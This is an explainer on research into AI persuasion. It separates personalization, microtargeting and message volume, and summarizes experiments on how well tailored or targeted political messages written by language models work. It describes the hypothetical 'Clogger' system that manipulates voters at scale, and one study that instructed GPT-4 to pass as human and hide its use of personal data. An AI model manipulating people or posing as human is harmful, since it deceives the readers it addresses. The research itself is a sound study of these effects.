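# Personalization, microtargeting and volume in AI persuasion risk

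## What personalization, microtargeting and volume each mean

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or intend to do. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of it concerns politics. Warnings about the technology usually combine three things: personalization (writing messages to fit one person), microtargeting (choosing who receives which message), and volume (the number of messages that a model makes affordable). These can vary independently, and a finding about one leaves most questions about the other two open.

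### How the worry took shape

The warnings became prominent in the spring of 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three speakers at a US Senate hearing on 16 May emphasised different risks. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether companies, campaigns or foreign actors might use models that predict survey answers to work out strategies for steering voters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this one of his greatest concerns and widened it to "one-on-one" interactive disinformation. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, had already warned the senators of persuasive lies "at a scale humanity has never seen before", according to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

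A month later, the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig combined all of this in an imaginary machine called Clogger. Their essay, which ran in Scientific American as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, gave Clogger the sole goal of maximizing its candidate's chance of winning. Clogger would write personalized texts, emails and social media posts for each voter, in unlimited numbers. It would learn by trial and error which messages change votes, and it would carry on running conversations with millions of people, adjusting to their replies. Fung and Lessig thought personal data was essential to Clogger, and that withholding any of it would make the machine less effective.

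The idea that personal data gives a campaign power over voters predates language models. In the 2016 US presidential race, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica targeted political advertisements using data on 50 million voters taken from Facebook, and journalists wrote about it for years. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) point out in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that researchers have had difficulty establishing that such techniques work. Language models still revived fears about microtargeting, because they seemed to remove the need for a person to write each version of a message.

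Clogger works only if several conditions hold. A model must be able to write text that changes minds, and its text must be more persuasive when it has facts about the reader. Someone must be able to identify the voters worth addressing. Extra messages must either reach more people or move the same people further. Researchers had begun to separate these claims before the Senate hearing. In January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, listed ways language models might change propaganda, with separate entries for cheaper production, larger campaigns, personalized chatbots and more persuasive text. They treated spreading a text and changing readers' beliefs as two further steps, neither of which cheap text accomplishes by itself. Later that year, Simon, Altay and Mercier, in *Misinformation reloaded*, sorted public warnings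 about misinformation into quantity, quality and personalization, and argued that all three kinds were overblown.

The 2024 elections seemed to bear them out. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic Yet* that the large effects people had predicted did not happen. But campaign chatbots have spread since then. Convos, which launched in 2025, worked on 10 campaigns in its first year and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. By the end of October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described a growing number of midterm campaigns that use chatbots to text voters, either to hear from them or to persuade them.

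The warning has also changed. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* predicts that AI will have unprecedented influence over beliefs, but expects this influence to come from "massive volumes of factual-sounding claims" and explicitly not from personalized messages.

### The terms, and a campaign to try them on

Suppose a campaign wants a city to vote for a new tram line, and has a language model at its disposal.

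*Personalization* means writing or adapting a message to fit facts about its recipient. The campaign could write to the 200 people who signed up for its newsletter and have the model fit each letter to the reader's street, age and job. This is personalization without microtargeting or high volume, because the campaign writes to everyone on the list and sends only 200 letters.

*Microtargeting* means choosing which people or small groups receive which message. The campaign could send a leaflet about traffic to people who drive to work and one about property values to homeowners near the route. Neither leaflet is written for an individual reader, and the campaign does not need a language model to do this.

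*Volume* is the number of messages or conversations produced, whether or not anyone sees them. The model could write 500,000 differently worded posts in favour of the tram for public social media accounts. This requires no information about individual readers and no choice of audience.

An *exposure* is one person seeing a message or taking part in a persuasive conversation. If 3,000 people each see one of those half a million posts, the campaign has a volume of 500,000 and 3,000 exposures. A single poster at the main station might get more exposures than that. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that misinformation has no effect on the world until someone sees it.

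The *effect per exposure* is the average change in attitude that one exposure causes, measured against an unexposed group. Some researchers call it potency. A *generic message* is written to persuade anyone and uses no facts about the recipient. It is the usual comparison for personalized messages.

Real campaigns combine personalization, microtargeting and volume. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, microtargeted voters it had identified as undecided, texting them with a chatbot from Convos. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). So about one recipient in a hundred had anything like a conversation. An unknown number of the others read the opening text, which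 also counts as exposure, though to much less material.

Many researchers say "microtargeting" when they mean personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts do so in the title of their study, in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote messages to suit the traits of people who had already been randomly assigned to receive them. In an interview, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024), they imagine a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who left education after high school getting very different messages. The message in this example varies with the recipient, but the audience could include everyone.

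"Volume" is ambiguous in a different way. The masses of claims in the King's College London warning can all come from one brief conversation, in which case they don't increase the number of messages or people reached. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) counted the fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation and called this count *information density*. It is a property of the content, so if it matters, it does so by changing the effect per exposure.

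Chatbots also make it harder to say what counts as personalization. Any competent chatbot answers what the person has just typed, so even a "generic" conversation adapts to the individual to some degree. When Hackenburg and colleagues report a gain from personalization, they mean the gain from giving the model, or training it on, information beyond what comes up in the conversation, such as the person's starting opinion and reasons for it.

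### How an experiment measures persuasion

Taylor won the Wisconsin race easily, but we can't tell from the result how much the chatbot contributed, because nobody knows how the same voters would have behaved without it. Experiments provide that comparison. Researchers recruit people, often through an online survey panel, and randomly assign them to groups. One group reads a persuasive message or talks to a persuasive chatbot, while the control group gets nothing persuasive on the topic. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else. Any difference in their later answers therefore comes from either the message or conversation or from chance, and statistical methods estimate how much of a difference chance could plausibly produce.

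The answers are usually ratings of agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, adults in the UK rated statements about British politics before and after talking to a chatbot. The effect was the average final rating in the group the chatbot tried to persuade minus the average in the control group. If the first group ends at 56 and the second at 50, the effect is 6 percentage points (pp). Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so this does not mean that 6 percent of people changed sides.

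Other researchers use other scales, and to compare across them they divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The same result can look quite different from one unit to the next. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had some participants hold one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It moved them by 0.36 SD. On the five-point scale of the survey that was 0.49 points, which would be about 12 points if the scale ran from 0 to 100. When the researchers treated one survey item as a ballot proposal and counted hypothetical votes, the side that the chatbot argued for gained 21 percentage points. All of these figures describe the same conversation, and a reader who compares the 21 with a 6 from a 0 to 100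 scale is comparing different things. (Eight weeks with a chatbot that raised the subject only where it fitted naturally moved people by 0.034 SD, largely because such openings seldom came up.)

Measuring personalization takes more than two groups, and Hackenburg and Margetts used four. The control group read nothing, the second group read a generic message, the third read a message tailored to their own traits, and the fourth read a message tailored to traits they did not have (*false targeting*). The generic effect is the generic group's average minus the control group's, and the gain from personalization is the tailored group's average minus the generic group's. False targeting serves as a check, because if a message written for somebody else works just as well, the fit between message and reader did not cause the persuasion. In their experiment, tailored messages had no significant advantage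 over generic ones.

Small gains are hard to detect. Suppose a study compares two groups of 1,000 people whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points (a made-up but reasonable figure). The standard error of the difference between their averages is 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.1 points, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points either way. That is small enough to detect a generic effect of 6 points easily, but distinguishing a personalization gain of 0.4 points from zero would take something like 30,000 people per group. Researchers can reduce that number by also asking for opinions beforehand, which lets them subtract much of the initial difference between people. Even so, a finding of "no significant gain" from a modest sample is compatible with a small real gain.

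Some studies ask people to rate how persuasive a message is, which is easier than measuring whether it persuaded them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes these perceived effects from actual ones, and cites experiments on charitable giving that show why the distinction matters. Changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect whether they donated.

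### A simple accounting

The pieces fit together in one line:

*total attitude shift = exposures × (generic effect per exposure + gain from personalization)*

The total is measured in person-points, where one person-point is one person moving one point on the 0 to 100 scale. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, though the gain of 0.4 pp is close to the 0.43 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues found when they pooled all their tests of personalization. The baseline campaign produces a million generic messages, and people see 100,000 of them.

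| What the campaign does | Messages produced | Exposures | Effect per exposure | Total shift (person-points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends generic messages | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 6.0 pp | 600,000 | – |
| Personalizes every message | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 6.4 pp | 640,000 | about +7% |
| Doubles its exposures | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 6.0 pp | 1,200,000 | +100% |
| Produces ten times as much, with no new exposures | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 6.0 pp | 600,000 | 0 |

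On these numbers, personalization has the same effect as reaching 7 percent more readers. To match a doubling of the audience, it would have to add 6 pp, the full effect of the generic message. Volume is not in the formula, so it can matter only indirectly, by producing more exposures or by letting a campaign test many versions and keep the strongest, which would raise the effect per exposure.

The formula treats the two factors as independent, but people might be more likely to open a letter that mentions their own street, or they might find it creepy and throw it away. The formula also uses attitudes measured immediately after exposure. In the one experiment where Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants a month later, less than half of the effect remained.

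It also assumes that the tenth exposure has as much effect as the first. If a second exposure moves a person only half as far as the first, showing everyone the message twice increases the total effect by 50 percent, while showing it once to twice as many people increases it by 100 percent.

The most important assumption for microtargeting is that everyone responds equally. If that were true, it would make no difference who received a message. Suppose instead that a message moves half of the voters by 10 points and the other half by 2. The average is still 6, and 100,000 exposures spread at random still produce 600,000 person-points. But the same message shown 100,000 times to only the responsive half produces a million, a gain of two thirds. This gain requires that voters differ this much and that the campaign can tell in advance which ones are responsive. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research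 that casts doubt on the first condition, finding that political messages tend to move people in broadly similar ways, whatever their demographic traits.

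## Choosing which message goes to which voter

A campaign that can afford only 100,000 exposures does best to use them on the voters who are easiest to persuade. If the tram campaign is writing to every household anyway, it only has to decide who gets the leaflet about traffic and who gets the one about property values. Since everyone gets a leaflet, it no longer matters that some voters are more persuadable than others. Sorting voters helps only if different leaflets work best on different voters.

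### What perfect matching is worth

The most that a campaign can gain by sorting voters into groups is

*gain from targeting = average over groups of (effect of that group's best message) − average effect of the single message that is best overall*

where larger groups count for more in both averages. Take two groups of equal size, younger and older voters, and two messages. Message A moves younger voters by 4 pp and older voters by 2. Message B moves them by 1 and 3.

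| What the campaign does | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends A to everyone | 4.0 pp | 2.0 pp | 3.0 pp |
| Sends B to everyone | 1.0 pp | 3.0 pp | 2.0 pp |
| Sends each group its best message | 4.0 pp | 3.0 pp | 3.5 pp |
| Guesses each person's group, 70 percent correctly | 3.1 pp | 2.7 pp | 2.9 pp |
| Picks A or B at random for each person | 2.5 pp | 2.5 pp | 2.5 pp |

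Perfect targeting adds 0.5 pp, or about 17 percent, to the effect of sending everyone A. If B moved older voters by 1.9 pp instead of 3, A would be the better message for both groups and targeting would add nothing, even though younger voters would still respond to A twice as strongly as older ones.

The half-point gain also depends on knowing which group each voter belongs to. A campaign that guesses right 70 percent of the time gets 2.9 pp, which is worse than not targeting at all, because sending B to a younger voter loses 3 points compared with sending A, while sending B to an older voter gains only 1. On these numbers, targeting beats sending everyone A only if more than 75 percent of the guesses are right.

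In the last row of the table, targeting beats random messages by one point, but half of that gain comes from knowing that A is the stronger message, which requires no targeting. Experiments that compare targeted messages with random ones have the same problem. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) showed people one of five advertisements attacking Joe Biden during the 2020 US presidential race and trained a model to predict how favourably they would view him afterwards. The control group saw advertisements picked at random. A model can beat that control group by dropping the weak advertisements for everybody, so the comparison can't isolate the value of matching advertisements to people.

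### Testing targeting against the best single message

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues simulated two issue campaigns, one for President Biden's immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, and one against a universal basic income.

The researchers began with a pretest, described in MIT News' *Study*, in which more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or, in the control group, got only basic information about the policy. They used the results to train a machine learning model to predict which advertisement would most persuade a person with given characteristics. In the next phase, they recruited over 5,000 people. Apart from a control group, each person saw the advertisement that had done best in the pretest, a random one, or the one the model picked for them.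 The researchers also varied the number of personal characteristics the model used, from one to four.

The model's picks were about 70 percent more persuasive than the single best advertisement. An advantage that large requires audiences to respond quite differently to the same advertisement. Suppose there are two equal groups, each with its own advertisement, and the effects are symmetrical. Each advertisement would have to move its own group by 5.1 pp and the other group by only 0.9 pp to give a best single effect of 3.0 pp and a targeted effect of 5.1 pp.

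Targeting people by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, gave as large an advantage as targeting them by several. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting by one characteristic did work, though "it's clearly not mind control". He also said, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", using "microtargeting" to mean targeting by several characteristics at once.

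Most of the useful differences between people on these issues may follow a single division such as party. But using more characteristics also makes the predictions less reliable. Suppose that 1,000 people watch each advertisement in a pretest and that their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. A single yes-or-no characteristic divides them into two groups of 500, and the margin of error for each group's average is about 2 points. Four such characteristics make 16 groups of around 60 people, with a margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than the effect of most political advertisements. Some of the advertisements that score best in those small groups will do so by luck. A machine learning model can reduce this problem by pooling data from similar people, but it can't add information that the pretest didn't collect.

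The 70 percent is also an average of two very different results. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to *Political micro targeting*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the research. The advantage on basic income must therefore have been much smaller. The formula suggests a possible reason. If the same argument against a basic income works best on both Democrats and Republicans, there is no advantage in sending them different messages.

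In a further experiment, Tappin and colleagues used a model to pick the topics on which each person seemed most persuadable. Participants watched professionally produced videos meant to move them to the left on those topics. Targeting this way clearly beat showing people untested advertisements, but it did not beat showing everyone a single pretested advertisement on the same issue, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the pretest.

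Even the immigration result comes from favourable conditions. Participants told the researchers about themselves, so the model did not have to guess their party or age, and they watched the advertisements because they were taking a survey. A real campaign would often have to infer these traits, and its errors would reduce the gain, as in the example of younger and older voters. It would also need something like the pretest. Rand pointed out that a company selling widgets can see who buys them and keep improving its targeting, whereas campaigns struggle to find out what voters think or how they voted.

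Giving a model more messages to choose from doesn't solve this either. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which a model assembled climate messages from interchangeable parts. Every message combined a positive, negative or neutral opening with a promised benefit, such as jobs or security, and policies for five areas, including homes and transport, which allowed for thousands of combinations. In March 2025, a representative sample of UK adults each made four choices between pairs of messages. The researchers trained the model on these choices and used it to predict what each person in a separate sample would like. They also built one broad message from the most popular option in each category.

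The broad message raised support for net zero policies from 42 percent in the control group to 52 percent. The individually assembled messages did worse overall, and did better than the broad one only among people who already favoured climate action. The model's predictions had some value, though, because messages predicted to be unpopular with a person reduced support by more than messages predicted to be popular increased it. Sorace and colleagues worry that this favours campaigns against a policy, since they could show each person the version they like least. Under the same formula, choosing an unpopular message for each person is worthwhile only if it reduces support by more than showing everyone the single most unpopular one.

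### How differently voters respond

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports an unusually large test of whether advertisements work better on some voters than on others. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the polling company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans in each of 29 weeks between March and election day. Some watched one or two current campaign advertisements, and the control group watched one for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. In total, the researchers ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people.

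On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Coppock and colleagues found little sign that these small averages hid large effects on particular people, perhaps with opposite effects on others, as political scientists had often suspected. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and it made little difference whether a candidate or an outside group paid.

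In the one partial exception they found, advertisements favouring Democratic candidates moved Democrats by 0.106 points on the five-point scale, while those favouring Republicans had no detectable effect on them. Republicans showed no such preference for their own side's advertisements. The result would have been of little use to Hillary Clinton's campaign in choosing messages, because it would only have considered advertisements favouring her. At most, the campaign could have used the result to target Democrats, most of whom already intended to vote for her.

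Coppock and colleagues concluded that campaigns should think carefully before paying for targeting or tailoring, but their evidence for uniform effects is weaker than it first appeared. They ran four statistical tests of whether effects were the same, two comparing experiments and two comparing subgroups of voters. The subgroup test for opinions of the candidates clearly rejected uniformity. For voting intentions, the paper gave the subgroup test a p-value of 0.96, which would mean that the subgroups differed less than chance alone would usually make them. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects this figure to 0.0961 and says that none of its eight corrections changes a conclusion. The corrected value still misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is hardly evidence that everyone responds alike.

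The stronger argument is the size of the differences. Across advertisements and subgroups, the researchers estimated that true effects on candidate favourability had a standard deviation of 0.15 points on the five-point scale, or a little under 4 points out of 100. Variation that small rules out a large hidden group of voters whom the right advertisement would sway strongly. It is still about three times the average effect, so targeting could produce a large percentage gain on a small base. If the best single advertisement moved people by 1.2 points out of 100, targeting that worked 70 percent better would add less than one point.

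So the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, and they also come from different settings. Voters in 2016 had firm opinions of Clinton and Trump, whereas few people in 2022 had probably thought much about the US Citizenship Act. A campaign can also vary its arguments about a policy more than its praise or criticism of a famous candidate. Tappin and colleagues trained a model specifically to find the best advertisement for each kind of person. Coppock and colleagues had roughly 250 people per condition in a typical week, before dividing them by party. Pooling the weeks gave them enough people to compare how the parties respond to advertising in general, but not to identify the best advertisement for Republicans. They also didn't measure personality or moral values, which many theories of tailoring rely on. But they tested real advertisements during a real campaign. Hewitt, Broockman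 and colleagues (2024) criticize much academic work for testing messages written by academics or showing advertisements outside a campaign.

Luke Hewitt's doctoral thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022), used large survey experiments to study how persuasion differs between messages and between people. Hewitt, who also worked on the 2023 study with Tappin, found that one message can be many times as effective as another with the same goal. Theories of persuasion could not reliably predict which messages would be strong. Tailoring messages to the values of particular subgroups gave mixed results from issue to issue. If that holds generally, a campaign with money for research should first find its strongest message and only then ask whether some group needs a different one.

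### When the platform chooses the audience

In all of these experiments, researchers decided who saw which message. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta makes much of that decision. Its system weighs an advertiser's bid, the quality of the advertisement and how likely a given user is to engage with it. Advertisers can describe the audience they want, but Meta's automated audience tool treats the description as a suggestion. Because predicted engagement depends partly on an advertisement's wording, two advertisements with identical settings can reach different people.

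El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested AI-written advertisements under these conditions. Three language models, including GPT-4o, wrote 780 advertisements for articles in the Guardian newspaper. Most were aimed at one of four groups (men, women, adults under 25 or adults over 54), and the rest at a general audience. They were written for whole groups, unlike messages that a model writes live for one person. The models personalized the texts by adopting a tone to suit the group, adding themes associated with it, or emphasizing parts of the article likely to interest it. For an article about hiking, the version for men might dwell on endurance and the version for women on the scenery.

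The researchers chose the highest-scoring texts for a single travel article and ran them in the UK for three days. They compared each group's personalized versions with a generic text and with a picture that had no text. None of the three kinds of personalization significantly raised engagement, which here means likes, shares, comments, saves and other interactions. Among women, 27 percent of those who saw the version with an adapted tone engaged with it, compared with 21 percent for the generic text and 26 percent for the picture alone. Among older adults, the version with an adapted tone got less engagement than the generic text, 14 percent compared with 19 percent.

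Personalization looked better on cost. In each of the four groups, a personalized version had the lowest cost per engagement or tied for it. For young adults, the cheapest personalized version cost 10 euro cents per engagement, compared with 13 for the generic text. El Fraihi and colleagues take this as a sign that Meta's delivery algorithm favours personalized advertisements even when users don't engage with them more. These results would be a poor basis for a budget, though, because each group had three personalized versions and only one generic one, so the cheapest was likely to be personalized even if personalization made no difference. For men and older adults, some personalized versions cost more than the generic text.

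The researchers also warn that this was not a properly randomized experiment. Meta's testing tool shows each version to a separate segment of the audience, but within each segment the algorithm still targets the users most likely to engage. A version may do well because its text was more appealing or because Meta found it a more receptive audience.

The researchers then removed all restrictions on age and gender and observed whom Meta showed the advertisements to. Every advertisement used the same picture and link, and each ran in 30 identical copies for 12 hours. Without any text, 63 percent of the people reached were men. Text in a tone meant for women reduced that to 54 percent, and the other two kinds of personalization for women reduced it to about 59 percent. Young adults made up 41 percent of the audience for the picture alone and 49 percent when the text emphasised parts of the article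 chosen for them. So a few AI-written sentences can partly shift who sees an advertisement, even when the advertiser doesn't specify an audience.

Older adults made up 14 percent of the audience for the picture alone, but only 8 percent when the text used a tone or themes meant for them. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system did not associate the article with older users to begin with, and that the added cues did not change this but made the advertisement seem less relevant to everyone else. A campaign that tailors its text to older adults could therefore reach fewer of them than one that does not.

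Such a platform microtargets whether or not a campaign asks it to, and its aim differs from the campaign's. Meta can observe engagement immediately, but not whether somebody has changed their mind about a tram line, which is the feedback Rand considers so hard to get in politics. In the example of younger and older voters, suppose each group clicks more on the message that persuades it less. A system that maximizes clicks would send B to younger voters and A to older ones. The average effect would be 1.5 pp, half of what the campaign would get by sending A to everyone.

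The Meta experiments do not show that this happens, and engagement and persuasion may often go together. But El Fraihi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and their advertisements only invited people to read about travel. People may like a political advertisement because they already agreed with it, or comment on it angrily. Others may scroll past without reacting and still change their opinion slightly.

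Asking people which advertisement they prefer doesn't reliably show which one will work best either. In a survey of 800 people, El Fraihi and colleagues found that men, women and young adults most often chose the generic text as the most appealing, although it had no significant advantage on Meta. Older adults expected people like themselves to prefer the version with an adapted tone, which had done poorly with their age group.

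Testing whether an advertisement that gets attention also persuades people requires a control group. Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* describes how Lubin, a former White House digital director, and Peter Koechley, a co-founder of the viral media site Upworthy, set up such a test for videos they had promoted on Facebook. Swayable, a company that runs experiments on advertisements, recruited people who resembled each video's Facebook audience. It showed some of them the video and the others an unrelated one, such as a public service announcement.

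## Written messages tailored to one reader

A campaign that chooses among finished advertisements can only use the arguments they contain. A language model can use information about each reader to write them a new message. Researchers have tried this with policy arguments, political advertisements, holiday offers and charity appeals. Their results seem to conflict because they compared the tailored messages with different things.

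### From personal facts to a message

In a typical experiment, participants first answer questions about themselves. Software copies some of the answers into a prompt (the model's written instructions), and participants read the model's text moments later. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 a list of attributes of "Person X" and asked for an argument of around 200 words to persuade this person of a given position. They also gave the model standing instructions to suit its arguments, tone and style to the person, never mention the personal details, and try to pass for a human. They wanted the largest possible effect, and people tend to think less of a message once they realize that it targets them or that an AI wrote it.

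Some teams then compare the tailored message with a generic one by the same model. Others compare it with a mismatched message, such as an advertisement for extraverts shown to an introvert. The choice matters because tailoring gives the model a second job besides making the strongest case. Suppose the model in the tram campaign learns that a reader is a retired nurse who goes to church. It may write about visiting friends and caring for the neighbourhood, and leave out the shorter travel times that would have convinced almost anyone. The gain over a generic message therefore has two parts:

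*gain from personalization = (tailored − mismatched) + (mismatched − generic)*

The difference in persuasiveness between a message matched to its reader and a generic one has two parts. The first is the effect of using correct facts about the reader instead of wrong ones. The second is the effect of giving the reader a message written for somebody else instead of a generic one, and it is usually negative. Researchers who compare only matched and mismatched messages measure just the first part, which can be positive even when a generic message would have been more persuasive than either.

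### Tailored and generic arguments about policy

Hackenburg and Margetts measured both parts using GPT-4 in July 2023, when it was the strongest model available to the public. They recruited 8,587 American adults through Prolific, a platform that pays study participants. Everyone reported ten facts about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of four issues and one of four conditions. About 64 percent got a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of these facts, 16 percent got a generic message, 10 percent got a falsely targeted one and 10 percent got no message. Everyone then answered five questions about their assigned issue.

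The table gives the effect of each kind of message on support for the position it argued for, compared with reading nothing.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 pp | 6.37 pp | 8.03 pp |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 pp | 11.94 pp | 4.21 pp |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 pp | 8.37 pp | 0.96 pp |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 pp | 1.07 pp | 0.14 pp |
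| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 pp | 6.20 pp | 3.12 pp |

Tailored messages did not significantly outperform the generic message on any issue. They did significantly worse on China, by about 40 percent, and on NATO, by about a third. On digital privacy, where the messages argued against stronger privacy rights, the tailored versions did 1.65 points better, which could easily be chance. Messages tailored to the wrong person did better by just as much, so a good fit with the reader can't be the reason. None of the messages about renewable energy had a detectable effect, perhaps because nearly everyone already agreed with them.

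On average, tailored messages were 1.37 points less persuasive than generic ones. That difference isn't significant either. The reported p-value of 0.226 implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of almost one. The experiment rules out a large gain from this kind of tailoring but is compatible with the 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later found in their pooled tests.

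Correctly tailored messages were 1.37 points less persuasive than generic ones. Messages tailored to the wrong person were 3.08 points less persuasive than generic ones, a statistically significant difference. Using the right facts about the reader instead of the wrong ones added 1.71 points, though this could be due to chance. The pattern was clearest for the NATO messages. Tailoring them to the wrong reader reduced their effect by 7.41 points, nearly all of it. Using the right facts added 4.66 points, so what GPT-4 wrote evidently depended on the reader, but correctly tailored messages were still less persuasive than generic ones.

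Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not help. Each additional attribute raised the effect by an estimated 0.13 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. No attribute, including party, was more useful than the others. Tappin and colleagues had also found no benefit from using extra characteristics, although their targeting did beat the best single message.

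The researchers also checked whether tailoring worked better on some groups than others. People aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did. Gender, education, politics, political engagement and religion made no significant difference. Because the researchers checked six traits, the age difference could be due to chance.

Readers noticed the tailoring only slightly. Those who got a tailored message were about 4 percentage points more likely than those who got the generic one to think their message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, and 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written it.

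Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best case for a policy may depend little on who is reading, so that a broadly convincing argument works better than one built around a person's age or religion. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. They cite an earlier evaluation of nine language models, none of which accurately reproduced the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. They also suspect reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and can push it towards the most common view within a group. Every Democrat then gets the message for the average Democrat, and many may find it off-putting or stereotyped.

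If GPT-4 misjudged its readers, a newer model that understands people better should also tailor messages better, but not if the strongest argument is the same for everyone. The researchers considered their result a lower bound on what models can do with personal data, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. Their participants also leaned liberal and Democratic.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024 with a more balanced sample and a harder task. Both again used GPT-4, but had it argue against whatever position a person already held. People without a position could get either side's argument, but a programming error in the first experiment gave them all the liberal one. The first experiment, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration. The second, with 1,819, was about whether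 teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom.

The researchers tested four ways of persuading people. One group read a single generic message. Another read a single message that GPT-4 wrote with access to their answers to questions on topics such as age, religion, income, occupation, home town and party. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued with them directly. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that uses questions to lead people to find their own reasons for changing. Control groups read or chatted about board games. Everyone answered the same three policy questions before and after.

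Nearly all the effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the generic message did about as well as the others. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the effects would grow step by step from the generic message to the motivational interview, but the motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. People's willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for followed a similar pattern.

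With around 300 people per condition in each experiment, the researchers could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between the methods, but they would have missed a gain of half a point. They argue that the results still count against the theories they were testing, which predict considerably larger gains.

GPT-4 had the participant's background in both kinds of conversation, and no group had a persuasive conversation without it, so the study could not separate the effect of personalization from the effect of the conversation itself. The two together had no detectable advantage over the generic message. However, the conversations were short, and the participants had not sought them out.

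Argyle and colleagues also checked how GPT-4 had used the personal facts. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts end up close together. The tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, so GPT-4 did write differently when it had facts about the reader. They then had GPT-4o summarize each text's main argument in one sentence, and compared these sentences in the same way. These clusters overlapped, which means that GPT-4 had changed the presentation but kept the argument.

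The researchers were pleased with this because they wanted to vary the tailoring without also varying the quality of the argument. But a good human persuader might talk to a shopkeeper about customers and to a parent about safety, and these experiments didn't measure how well a model would do if it changed its argument that much between readers.

### Matching messages to personality

Studies that tailor messages to personality have found more favourable results. Most of these studies use the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People high in openness look for new experiences, while people low in it are more comfortable with the familiar and traditional.

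Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, began with ten real political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK between 2019 and 2021. A language model estimated how much the text of each would appeal to people high in openness. British participants rated how persuasive they found each advertisement on a scale from 1 to 5 and filled in a questionnaire about their own openness. The researchers then calculated how badly each advertisement suited each person:

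*mismatch = | openness of the person − openness of the advertisement |*

In the first study, with 440 people, each additional standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 standard deviations. In the second, with about 800 people, it lowered the rating by 0.08.

Two further studies, each with about 800 people, tested whether AI could do the tailoring. GPT-3 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT received a definition of openness and rewrote existing advertisements to appeal to people high or low in it. The researchers used the ten pairs from each model whose two versions differed most. With ChatGPT's versions, a standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 points, less than one point on a scale from 0 to 100. With GPT-3's, it lowered the rating by 0.01, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The matching effect was smaller for the AI versions than for the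 advertisements that campaigns had run. Participants never saw the original of a rewritten advertisement, so the studies can't show whether the rewriting improved it.

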